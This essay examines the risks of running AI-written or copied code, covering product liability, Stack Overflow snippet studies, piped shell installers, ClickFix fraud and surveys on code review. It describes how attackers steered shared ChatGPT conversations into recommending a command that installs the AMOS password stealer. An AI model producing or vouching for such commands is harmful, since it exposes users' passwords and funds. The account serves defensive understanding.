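Protection for speech does not rule out liability for harm. Krause remarked that the First Amendment does not absolutely protect manufacturers when defective code in their products causes damage. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a chatbot's conversations with a teenager who later died by suicide. At an early stage, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

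The European Union addresses software more directly in its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as a manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Injured people must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes the loss of data such as family photographs, but not of data used for professional purposes, so a developer who loses a week's work could not claim for it under these rules.

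The directive does not specify how to treat a script that an AI writes for one person. Its preamble states that information is not a product, and it classes the "mere source code" of software as information. But a shell script is both source code and a working program. The directive also treats files that control machines such as 3D printers as products, which suggests that a text's function can make it a product. A claimant could avoid the problem by arguing that the AI system is the defective product and the script only its output. A court would then have to decide whether one bad script shows that the system is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given that every such system makes mistakes.

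AI companies' contracts put most of the risk on the user. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for users outside Europe required people to evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate, which assumes that they can judge the code. The terms also capped the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Such a cap cannot limit a claim under the EU directive. However, the directive lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault, and a provider could argue that a user who ran a script without reading it was at fault.

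## Copying code from Stack Overflow

Programmers ran strangers' code long before they could ask an AI for it. From 2008, a leading source was Stack Overflow, a website where people post programming questions and other users answer, often with a few lines of sample code called a snippet. Users can vote answers up or down, comment on them, and correct them even years later. The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. By December 2017, the site had over 13 million answered questions, according to Baltes (2018). A programmer with an error message could usually search the web and find that someone had already asked about it.

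For April Fools' Day 2021, Stack Overflow pretended it would start charging people to copy from its site. The joke required software that detected every copy, and the company published two weeks of the resulting data (Stack Overflow, 2021). One in four people who visited a question copied something within five minutes, and visitors made 40.6 million copies in total. They copied from code blocks more than ten times as often as from the surrounding text. About 86% of the copies came from visitors who had no account or had not logged in, so they could not vote or comment on what they copied.

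Kyle Pollard, who built the joke, said that copying had been necessary early on, but with experience it became more a matter of understanding an answer and rewriting it. The software did not record which text people copied or what they did with it, so it could not show how many visitors had reached that stage.

### Working code and secure code

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking for*, tested how the source of an answer affects the program. They gave 54 people who had programmed for Android phones the same unfinished app and four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation, and a third only two books. The fourth group could use the books and anything on the web. Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution, and the researchers had checked that every source contained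 a secure one. They did not tell participants that they were interested in security.

In a later magazine article, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) reported how many solutions worked and how many of those were secure. The groups were almost equal in size.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
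| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |

The Stack Overflow and documentation groups produced the same number of solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group produced 14 more working solutions, but also 14 more insecure ones. People in the documentation group often understood what they had to do but could not turn it into code. Their failures were frustrating but mostly harmless, since an app that doesn't work never reaches customers.

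The participants who were free to choose their sources read more official documentation than Stack Overflow pages. But as time ran out, they often pasted in a snippet from Stack Overflow, and their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. Most participants were students, so the experiment is weaker evidence about experienced developers. The 14 professionals completed slightly more tasks than the others, but their working solutions were no more secure.

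### A certificate check that accepts everything

One of the four tasks was to give the app an encrypted connection to a server. When an app opens such a connection, the server sends a certificate, a signed file that identifies the server. The app checks that the certificate is valid and names the right server. In the experiment, the certificate named a different address from the one the app was contacting, so Android refused the connection and displayed an error.

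A developer who searches for that error may find a snippet that replaces Android's certificate check with a custom one, roughly `checkServerTrusted(...) { }`. Android calls this method to verify the server, and the method is supposed to raise an error if the server can't be trusted. In the snippet the method is empty, so it never raises an error and the app accepts any certificate.

This makes the snippet easy to misjudge, because a reader looking for a harmful instruction will not find one. The snippet also does what the developer wanted. The error disappears, the app connects, and every test with the real server succeeds. Some people knowingly copy insecure code. One participant in the experiment said "I know this is a very bad idea" about a snippet and then used it. Other developers have switched off certificate checks while testing an app and forgotten to switch them back on.

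When the app ships, its users see a working login page, but anyone who controls the Wi-Fi network in a café can pose as the server and read the passwords the app sends. Limiting the app's permissions would not help much, because the app needs both the password and the network to do its job. The developer can fix the app with an update, but cannot take back passwords already stolen. Unlike the developer, the app's users normally neither see the code nor choose to include it.

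In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) measured how often code from the site reached real apps. They collected 3,834 distinct security-related snippets from Android discussions. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of them by hand as secure or insecure, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier. Applied to the full set, it classified about 30% of the snippets as insecure. The researchers then searched 1.3 million free apps from Google's app store for close matches, comparing code structure so that renamed variables would not hide a copy.

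Security-related snippets appeared in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. The second figure is so much higher than 30% because of the empty certificate check, which appeared in 180,388 apps, about 92% of those with an insecure snippet.

The number of apps whose developers copied that check from Stack Overflow is probably lower. An empty method has no structure to compare, so the researchers matched it by its name, which Android requires. An app would match even if its developer had typed the empty method or let an editing program generate it. Fischer and colleagues concede that they cannot prove where any snippet came from, but they consider Stack Overflow a very likely source because developers relied on it heavily and snippets with more views appeared in more apps. The other insecure snippets required a closer match, so the number of apps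 containing them, 43,941 or 3.4%, is a safer estimate of the copying.

Most of the apps with insecure connection code matched snippets in questions, although many matched an answer as well. People often post code in a question because something is wrong with it, and only answers can be marked as accepted.

### Corrections and copies

Code from the site also spread into GitHub projects, where other programmers could copy it again. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) reviewed 72,483 C++ snippets that had each appeared in at least one GitHub project. They found security flaws in 99, about one in 730, but those 99 had spread to 2,859 projects. The rate is far below the 30% that Fischer and colleagues found, partly because Fischer's team looked only at code that handles security, where mistakes are easier to make.

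After an earlier version of the C++ study, the researchers told the owners of affected projects about the flaws. Some owners fixed them and others chose not to, according to The Register's *Surprise! Copying crummy code from Stack Overflow leads to vulnerable GitHub jobs* (2019).

Anyone who notices a flaw in code on Stack Overflow can point it out there for later visitors to see. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, by Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, traces one such correction. In August 2009 a user posted an answer about handling XML, a common data format, with code that could let an attacker read confidential data. In January 2012 a version of the code entered Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search system. About nine years later somebody pointed out the flaw in a comment, and in March 2021 a user corrected the answer. Lucene-Solr still contained the old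 version when the researchers checked.

They found 43 popular projects that had missed a security fix in this way, counting only flaws that someone eventually noticed. On average, the first warning appeared on Stack Overflow almost three years after a project adopted the insecure code, and another ten months passed before someone corrected the answer.

People who write answers are usually willing to correct them. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 201 of the site's most reputable answerers. Of these, 131 had been warned that their code was out of date, and only 26 of those said they rarely or never fixed it. But correcting an answer does not change the copies, and a developer who copied the code may not remember where it came from. *Attribution Required* found that at least two thirds of copied Java snippets in GitHub projects had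 no link to their source.

### Votes as a guide to security

Votes on Stack Overflow were a poor guide to security for people who copied code without reviewing it. In Fischer and colleagues' data, answers with secure code had an average score of 4.8, against 4.4 for those with insecure code. Insecure answers that carried a security warning averaged 15.5, while those without one averaged 6.2. Apps were also more likely to contain insecure snippets that had warnings than those that did not. Popular answers get more readers, which leads to more votes, more copying and a better chance that someone spots the flaw, so these figures do not show that warnings attract people to insecure code.

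Voters mostly reward an answer for solving the problem, and the empty certificate check solves the problem the developer can see. Acar and colleagues examined the 41 relevant discussions their participants had visited. Ten offered only insecure code, and just three of those discussed the risks. Discussions that covered security did have more votes than those that did not. Discussions with secure code also had higher scores than those with insecure code, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

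### Public answers and private ones

An AI's answer normally has no votes or later comments. The history of Stack Overflow suggests that their absence matters less to the first person who copies the code than to later users, because votes were a poor guide to security and warnings often came years too late. A flawed public answer could mislead thousands of people, but one knowledgeable reader could correct it for all later visitors. If a chatbot gives a thousand people the same flawed code in private conversations, a user who spots the mistake can fix only their own copy. The company that runs the chatbot may correct the model, but only after it learns of the problem.

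Because Stack Overflow answers are public, Fischer and colleagues could also study the damage by downloading every post on the site and looking for the same code in apps. Outsiders cannot do this with private chats, and a model may write the same flaw differently for each user, which makes copies harder to recognise.

The other difference is that code from Stack Overflow usually had to be adapted. Most snippets were fragments, so the programmer had to find the right place for them, change the names and supply missing parts. This required the programmer to look at the code and know roughly where it belonged, though not necessarily to understand it. Acar and colleagues watched one participant scroll through snippets and complain, "I do not understand this, and nobody explains it." A chatbot that has the user's file can return a finished version with the right names already in it, and a coding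 agent can save it to disk itself. Because the code already fits, the programmer loses much of the remaining reason to read it, regardless of how often such code is flawed.

A chatbot has a clear advantage for the participant who complained, because it will explain the code when asked. It can also fit a secure solution to the user's program, which the people who read the official documentation often failed to do themselves. But the explanation comes from the same system as the code, whereas on Stack Overflow a stranger with no stake in the answer could disagree with it.

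By 2026 programmers had largely stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow. The site received 207,169 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026 (Cornelißen, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, 2026). AI is not the only cause, since the monthly number had already fallen to 109,120 by November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions as duplicates and its harsh tone towards beginners. But the steepest fall came after ChatGPT's release, to 17,915 questions in December 2024. In Stack Overflow's own surveys, the share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026).

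People can still read old answers, so the number of new questions is only one measure of the site's use. In a reply to reports of the site's death, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company cited a 2026 survey in which 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported using the site to check AI answers. They can do this only for problems that somebody has discussed publicly, and with fewer than a thousand new questions a month, the site will have little on recently released software.

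## Piping scripts into a shell and pasting commands from chatbots

A programmer who copies a snippet from Stack Overflow at least has it on the screen. Many software projects offer an installation method that skips even that. In 2015 Sandstorm, a startup whose software let people run web apps on their own servers, offered new users this line:

`curl https://install.sandstorm.io | bash`

The program `curl` fetches whatever is at a web address, in this case an installation script. The vertical bar, known as a pipe, sends the script to Bash instead of letting `curl` print it on the screen. Bash then runs the script with the user's permissions, although the user has read only the web address and not the commands. The project can also change the script at any time, so two people who enter the same line a week apart may run different programs.

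### When the download stops halfway

Bash starts executing a piped script before the download has finished, as aris1009 points out in *curl | bash is BAD*. If the connection drops, the commands that arrived first have already run. An installer might remove the old version of a program and never add the new one.

The connection can also break in the middle of a command. Suppose a script cleans up with `rm -rf ~/.cache/installer`, and the connection ends just after the first slash. Bash treats the end of the text as the end of the command, runs `rm -rf ~/` and deletes the user's home directory. A break at that character is very unlikely for any one user, but many people will download a popular script over bad connections.

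Careful authors guard against interrupted downloads by putting the entire script inside a function, a named block of commands that runs only when it is called, and calling it on the last line. Bash has to read the closing brace before it can accept the function, so if the download stops earlier, Bash reports a syntax error and runs none of the script. This doesn't protect users from a script that is harmful when complete.

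Users can protect themselves by saving the script to a file and reading it before running it. However, many installers download a compiled program, which almost nobody can read, so even a careful reader sees only part of what will run.

### The dispute over one-line installers

Critics object that the command does not check the script it downloads. In *Making curl|bash suck a tiny bit less* (2016), jdarcy accepted that HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites use, stops outsiders from altering the script on its way to the user. But if an intruder has replaced the script on the project's own server, HTTPS will deliver the replacement. *The curl | sh install line is a supply-chain decision* (dstreefkerk, 2026) gives the real example of Codecov, a code-testing company whose Bash script attackers altered in 2021.

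Reading the code first does not fully solve the problem either. A server can send one version of a script to a browser and another to `curl`. A web page can also put text on the clipboard that differs from what it displays, which, as dstreefkerk notes, defeats the usual advice to read a line before running it.

Kenton Varda of Sandstorm answered the critics in *Is curl|bash insecure?* (2015). He agreed that the command "smells funny" because it so obviously gives a website full access to the user's system. But he argued that software on Linux traditionally gets the full authority of whoever runs it, however it was installed. Most package managers, the programs that install software from a catalogue, even run a package's own scripts with an administrator's rights. He advised people who wanted to install Sandstorm without fully trusting it to give it a separate machine, real or virtual.

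He also pointed out that Firefox, Chrome and the Rust programming language were all mainly installed through HTTPS downloads. A malicious Firefox installer could do as much damage as a malicious script, yet few people object to downloading Firefox. *curl to sh*, another defence of the practice, makes the same argument about Docker, a widely used tool for running programs in containers, and asks why someone who trusts the company behind it enough to run its software should distrust its website.

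Varda conceded that signing would add some protection. A developer signs a release with a private key kept off the web server, and the user checks the signature with a matching public key. An intruder who controls only the server cannot forge the signature. But if users fetch the public key from the same server, the intruder can replace the key as well. Sandstorm therefore introduced an optional signed installation and suggested checking its developers' keys through Keybase, a service that linked keys to people's accounts on sites such as GitHub and Twitter. An attacker was unlikely to control all of those accounts.

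Varda is right that running a one-line installer requires no more trust than downloading an unsigned program from the same publisher over HTTPS and running it unread, provided the installer's author has guarded against interrupted downloads. The critics have shown that both methods are weak, which supports signing software but gives little reason to prefer the download button.

### A chatbot in place of the publisher

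The defence assumes that the user knows who the publisher is and has some reason to trust them. Sandstorm had a reputation to lose. Its developers had written the script on purpose, and its users normally all got the same one, so one careful reader could warn the rest. These conditions make HTTPS useful, because it confirms that the script came from Sandstorm's site.

When a chatbot repeats the official installation line of a project such as Sandstorm, the defence of piping it into a shell still works as long as the address is right. The user is trusting the project, and the chatbot has only looked up the command. A wrong address may belong to a stranger. Models have also recommended installing packages that did not exist. The user can check the line against the project's own website in a minute, without understanding the script.

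A command that the chatbot wrote itself does not meet the assumption. The AI company is well known and has a reputation, but nobody there has seen the command, and no other reader has had a chance to correct it. The command is often short and entirely visible, while the installer's script is not shown, but this advantage helps only people who can read shell commands.

### Fraud by pasted command

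Criminals profit on a large scale from people who paste commands they cannot understand. In a fraud called ClickFix, a website displays a fake problem and presents a harmful command as the solution. The fake problem is often a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from bots. The site copies the command to the visitor's clipboard and displays instructions to open a terminal or the Windows Run dialog (a small box that runs whatever the user enters), paste the command, and press Enter. The command usually downloads a program that steals passwords.

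The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) dates the technique to early 2024. In May 2026 it warned of a campaign that used hacked WordPress sites against Australian organisations. A July 2025 advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported that the FBI had seen the ransomware group Interlock use the technique.

ClickFix attacks get past email filters, browser sandboxes and other defences against malicious downloads because users run the command themselves, according to Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix*. Security software often classes the action as legitimate, since administrators enter commands all day. The oracle proposals relied on a person between the answer and its effect as a safeguard, but a ClickFix attacker needs that person to get past the other safeguards.

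Estimates of how common ClickFix is depend on what each company counts. The security firm ESET (2025) reported a rise of more than 500%, which made ClickFix the second most common attack method after phishing, with nearly 8% of all the attacks it blocked. Microsoft (2025) gave a far higher figure, 47% of attacks against 35% for phishing, but this is a poor guide to attacks in general. It covers only how attackers first got in, and only in notifications from Defender Experts, a service in which Microsoft's staff watch for intrusions at customer organisations. Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates breaches, attributed only 10% of its cases that year to social engineering (manipulating people) and another 6% to phishing.

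ESET (2026) found that ClickFix detections rose by 108% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ReliaQuest ranked ClickFix as the leading way of delivering malware between March and May. In late October it still ranked first worldwide in Netskope Threat Labs' data, although it had fallen 31% from the previous period.

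### A shared conversation about disk space

On 5 December 2025 the security company Huntress investigated a Mac infected with Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, a program criminals use to steal passwords. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the investigators found a Google search for "Clear disk space on macOS" rather than the phishing email or fake installer they had expected.

Links to two conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared near the top of the results. Both chatbots let users publish a conversation as a web page. The victim opened the ChatGPT link and found numbered steps, a command for the Terminal app, and assurances that the command would safely remove unneeded data without touching personal files. The victim then ran the command.

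The command downloaded AMOS, which asked for the Mac's password and used it to gain administrator rights. The program looked for saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent what it found to the attackers. It also restarted itself whenever it stopped.

The page was a real ChatGPT conversation on OpenAI's website, but an attacker had created it. HTTPS confirmed that the text came from chatgpt.com, not who had steered the conversation, and the victim took it for ChatGPT's advice. Varda's defence fails here because the publisher the victim trusted had not chosen the content.

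Huntress does not class the case as ClickFix because there was no fake test or error message. The victim had a real problem and went looking for help. The case is more relevant to AI answers than most ClickFix attacks, because asking a chatbot how to free disk space is sensible and a genuine answer may also contain a Terminal command. The victim read the answer but could not tell from it what the command would download.

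The victim also decided to run the command and later typed the password, which gave the program far more power. Removing AMOS would not recover stolen passwords. The victim could change them, but probably could not reverse a transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet.

Huntress got similar results from several other searches about Mac storage. AppleInsider's *Latest macOS malware uses trusted search AI to dupe users* describes the links as sponsored, while Huntress says they were highly ranked and appeared above the ordinary results. In a parallel campaign, the attackers certainly paid for placement. Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025) describes Google ads that led to a shared conversation posing as an installation guide for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. In *New AMOS infection vector highlights risks around AI adoption*, the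 investigation firm Kroll reports a case it found in which the attackers had presented the command as a troubleshooting step.

### Warnings at the moment of pasting

Apple responded in March 2026 with macOS 26.4. A Mac may now interrupt a paste into Terminal with the alert "Possible malware, Paste blocked", which lists chat agents among the places where scammers offer instructions to paste text into Terminal. According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, the alert appears only if the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common programming tools, and the text comes from an app such as a browser or a messaging program. It then appears regardless of what the text contains, and the user can dismiss it by choosing "Paste Anyway".

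These conditions spare programmers constant warnings and direct the warning at people who rarely use Terminal. They would probably have covered many people who search for help with a full disk. But the Mac shows the same warning for every command, whether it is the harmless `rm -r ~/.cache` or one that installs AMOS. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* advises people not to paste a command unless they are certain what it does and where it came from, but someone who asked a chatbot because they did not know how to clear a cache can seldom be certain what the command does.

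Apple's second protection works even if the user doesn't know that a command is dangerous. When someone pastes a command into any terminal program, XProtect, the Mac's built-in malware scanner, follows the processes that the command starts. It blocks them if they contact a known malicious address or behave like known malware. This can stop an attack even after the user has approved the command, but it may miss new malware. It may also miss a chatbot's mistake, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, because that command contacts no malicious address.

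To avoid the Terminal warning, attackers soon began directing Mac users to Script Editor, another Apple program that runs commands, according to ReliaQuest findings reported by Palmer. Apple's third protection scans the kind of scripts that Script Editor runs, but blocks only those that match known malware.

Windows Terminal already warned users who pasted text containing a line break, which can make a command run immediately. *Attack Techniques* (text/plain, 2024) observed that the warning helps only if users have some idea they might be under attack. According to heise online's *Users start malware*, Microsoft saw a widespread campaign in February 2026 that sent victims to Windows Terminal instead of the Run dialog. ReliaQuest recommends that organisations restrict the Run dialog and the clipboard, which removes the opportunity for attack instead of relying on each employee's judgment.

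In 2026, Opera added Paste Protect, a browser feature that warns users about malicious clipboard content. Opera describes it as the first built-in defence against ClickFix in a major browser, according to Engadget's *Opera's new security feature stops copy paste attacks from malicious websites*.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), a column on a long-running Mac website, blames the habit of pasting commands, whereas all these measures treat the pasted command as the problem. Mac users once learned to solve problems with menus and windows, it argues, but they have since learned from search engines, and now AI assistants, to enter "magic spells" in Terminal. In April 2026 the site also criticised Apple for telling administrators to copy and paste a nearly unintelligible command, with only a brief explanation, to prepare for a change in network security.

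Chatbot makers could act earlier than Apple because they host the shared conversations. They could scan these pages for commands that download and run programs, or add a clear notice at the top that a stranger directed the conversation. Huntress reports no such change by OpenAI or xAI, and advises users not to run Terminal commands from unfamiliar sources, even when the commands appear on a trusted site.

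## Whether people read AI-written code before they run it

Many people now choose to run AI-written code they cannot judge. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called this habit vibe coding. He described telling an AI what he wanted, accepting all its changes without reading them, and pasting error messages back until they went away. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

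People soon applied the term "vibe coding" to almost any programming with AI. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, keep closer to Karpathy's meaning. They define vibe coding as producing software mainly by describing goals in ordinary language and prompting repeatedly, with minimal review of the code. Under this definition, a developer who asks an AI for a function and then studies it line by line is not vibe coding.

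Several research teams have asked people whether they check AI-written code, but the answers are hard to compare, partly because "checking" can mean very different things.

### Reading, understanding, testing and running

Suppose an AI writes a script that deletes cached files more than 30 days old. The user can read the script, which just means looking through its text. They understand it if they can predict which files it will delete. They can test it on a folder of old and new dummy files and check whether the right ones are left. Or they can run it on the real folder and see what happens.

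People often do one of these without the others. Fawzy and colleagues cite research by Zi and colleagues in which beginning computer science students succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that tested their understanding of AI-written code. A scientist in a survey described below had an AI write a function with "heavy math" that the scientist did not fully understand, and tested it by checking that it returned the expected results.

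Unreviewed execution means running code that nobody has read closely enough to predict what it will do. The danger depends on what the code can access. Running code to see what happens works well for a chart, because a bad chart does no harm and the user can ask for another. But with the deletion script, the files are gone by the time the user sees the result. Tests can be dangerous too, as when Guillemot lost a home directory to a test of a deletion script.

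### How researchers check

In the summer of 2025, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty surveyed researchers who write code, most of them at US universities, for *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). They asked each person to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they had decided that the output was acceptable. They then sorted 506 usable accounts by the kinds of checking mentioned, which could be more than one per account.

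| Way of checking | Accounts | Share of all 506 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart it produced | 82 | 16.2% |
| Running automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain the code | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asking another person | 10 | 2.0% |

Some of the four in five researchers who didn't mention reading the code may still have read it before running it. People answered in their own words, and O'Brien and colleagues counted only what they explicitly mentioned. Someone who skimmed a script before running it may have thought that only the run was worth mentioning. Another 36 accounts contained no usable answer about checking. The team counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person referred to a set of automated tests, because earlier research had found that scientists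 seldom write such tests.

The percentages also don't show whether people read the code before or after running it. One respondent usually reviewed code after seeing whether it worked, and admitted to "frequently running untested code". Another read less of the code and relied more on running it as a program grew longer and more complicated.

In 31 of 88 accounts of fixing errors, people mentioned running the code and no other check. Running the code is a weak test, since even the empty certificate check from Stack Overflow would have passed it.

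More experienced programmers were no more likely to report reading the code, and they did not report more kinds of checks. People's confidence that they could judge the AI's output was almost unrelated to the number of checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This confidence was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30).

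In most accounts, the person who asked for the code also decided to run it and judged the result. The published results do not cover what permissions the code had or whether people had backups. The most common task was handling data, such as cleaning or merging files. If a script reads the original measurements and writes a new file, the researcher can delete a bad result and try again. But if it overwrites the only copy of the measurements, checking the output afterwards will not recover them. One careful respondent avoided this by making two small mock files whose right answer was easy to work out.

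### What vibe coders report

In a 2025 review of 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources on vibe coding, Fawzy and colleagues found 132 passages about checking code. Of these, 48 (36%) described skipping checks, 38 (29%) described testing or editing by hand, 24 (18%) described trusting the code without verifying it, and 13 (10%) described asking the AI to find its own mistakes.

These percentages are shares of passages rather than people, and one article could supply several passages. The selection also favoured careless users, because the team looked for accounts of minimal testing or review and excluded experienced developers who supervised the AI closely without skipping checks. The 36% is therefore weak evidence of how often programmers in general skip checks, but it shows that people openly describe doing so.

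In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), the same three researchers then surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 people with no programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Participants rated the statement "I run AI-generated code without checking it first" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median was 2 in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly. However, the spread of the answers implies that about a quarter of the people without training agreed.

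Participants in all three groups also tended to agree both that they reviewed or tested code carefully before using it and that they usually ran it once to see if it worked. Many may read the code before running it, while others may count a quick trial run as the check. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish between these habits.

The groups differed more clearly when asked how often they checked AI-written code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always did, and only people without training said they never did. Practice seemed to explain the difference. People who spent more time coding without AI checked more often, and once the researchers accounted for such habits, which of the three groups someone belonged to no longer predicted how often they checked.

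The untrained group also tended to agree that they sometimes gave up on fixing errors because they could not understand the AI's code, while professionals tended to disagree. People who can't understand a program when it fails probably can't understand it when it seems to work either, so they may do little to check it beyond watching it run.

Self-described vibe coders mostly claim to check their code, which is odd because minimal review is part of the definition of vibe coding. They probably use the term loosely and exaggerate how careful they are, both to some extent.

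### Professional habits

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026). Several said they reviewed AI-written code more strictly when it was going into production than when it was internal or experimental. One described reading through the code and following its function calls before running it locally. Another said "I become lazy with AI tools" and admitted to no longer reading the code line by line.

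It makes sense to spend more effort on code that customers will depend on, but engineers who decide how closely to read based on who will use the code may read least carefully when their own files are at stake. An internal script for tidying a developer's own disk normally runs with all of that developer's permissions. It may also go straight from the AI to the terminal, while production code often has to pass automated tests and a colleague's review first.

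Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and reported that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. Sonar benefits if people worry about this gap, and the survey's wording may exaggerate it. Few sensible developers fully trust any code, and the 48% excludes a developer who checks nine changes out of ten.

In another way, the 48% may be too reassuring. Developers normally run their code, often many times, before they commit it (record a new version in the project's history), so a developer who always reads code before committing it may still have run it unread. The question also doesn't cover commands that are never committed, such as one pasted into a terminal once to free some disk space.

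In research summarised by DZone, a website for programmers, about 75% of developers read every line of the AI-written code and about 56% made major changes to it. The summary deals largely with experienced developers and complex codebases, where people have both the ability and a strong reason to read the code, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

### Pull requests with no reader

Public code projects keep a record of who reviewed each change. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which other people can discuss before somebody merges or rejects it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined the histories of public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for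 pull requests written by people.

This suggests that projects became more careful after an initial period of merging agents' work unchecked. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if more changes now get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less carefully.

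The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. For the oracle proposals, the developer is still a human between the output and its effect, but has an interest in getting the task finished.

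GitHub can record that someone approved code, but not how closely they read it. Agents' pull requests were merged several times faster than people's and drew less discussion per changed line. This could be because reviewers read them hastily or because the changes were simpler. A project can usually reverse a bad merge, but it may not be able to undo what the code did when it ran. The agent may also have run the code repeatedly before anyone saw the pull request.

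Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. When asked what they would do if part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it, 19.4% said they would block a human-written change and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written one.

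*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar attitude towards changes that have passed automated tests. Reviewers said whether they would accept such a change without further explanation. For refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing. But the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation, so the true effect of AI authorship may be smaller.

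### Whether reading catches mistakes

When people judge actual code, they may be less suspicious of AI than they say. For *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a suggested revision. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code. The researchers labelled the revision as either human or AI work and took into account whether the revision was correct.

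Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no detectable effect, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. Labels could still matter in other settings, and accepting one small revision is a narrower decision than approving a whole pull request. Still, reviewers who say in surveys that they hold AI to a higher standard may not do so when they review code.

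Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller experiments in which labelling code as machine-written did have some effect. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted slightly fewer pull requests when the supposed author was a machine, but the study concerned an older type of automated repair tool. Tang and colleagues studied 28 students and found that telling them an AI had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved some of their results.

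The effect of complexity is more worrying than the label's lack of effect, because careful reading matters most when a program is hard to understand. An "AI wrote this" warning may do little for someone who can't follow a 300-line script, and shorter programs might help more.

Professionals can also miss problems in code they have ample opportunity to inspect. Bappy and colleagues watched 14 of the engineers do a programming task with Gemini, Google's AI. Only two uncovered security problems that the task had not mentioned, although all 14 had just discussed security in their interviews. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the incoming request, which would let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its reply described an attack the engineer had not considered.

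The engineers' experience did not predict which of them found a problem, but with only two successes this is weak evidence. The research setting probably mattered too. One engineer was satisfied with the code for the research but said the same result would not be good enough at work.

Reading code before running it can still be useful. Singh and colleagues compared simple code with complex code. They did not compare reading the code with skipping it, so their experiment cannot show how many mistakes reading prevents. Reading also catches different mistakes from running. A trial run immediately reveals a crash or a mislabelled chart, which a reader could easily miss, but a reader who knows the notation can spot a stray `~/` in a deletion command before it deletes any files.

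It is reasonable to run a charting script first and read it only if the chart looks wrong. A script that deletes, overwrites or sends something should be read before it is run, or tested where it cannot do damage. The surveys do not separate these cases, so a respondent who skips reading may be taking a serious risk or none.

### Measuring the pause before a run

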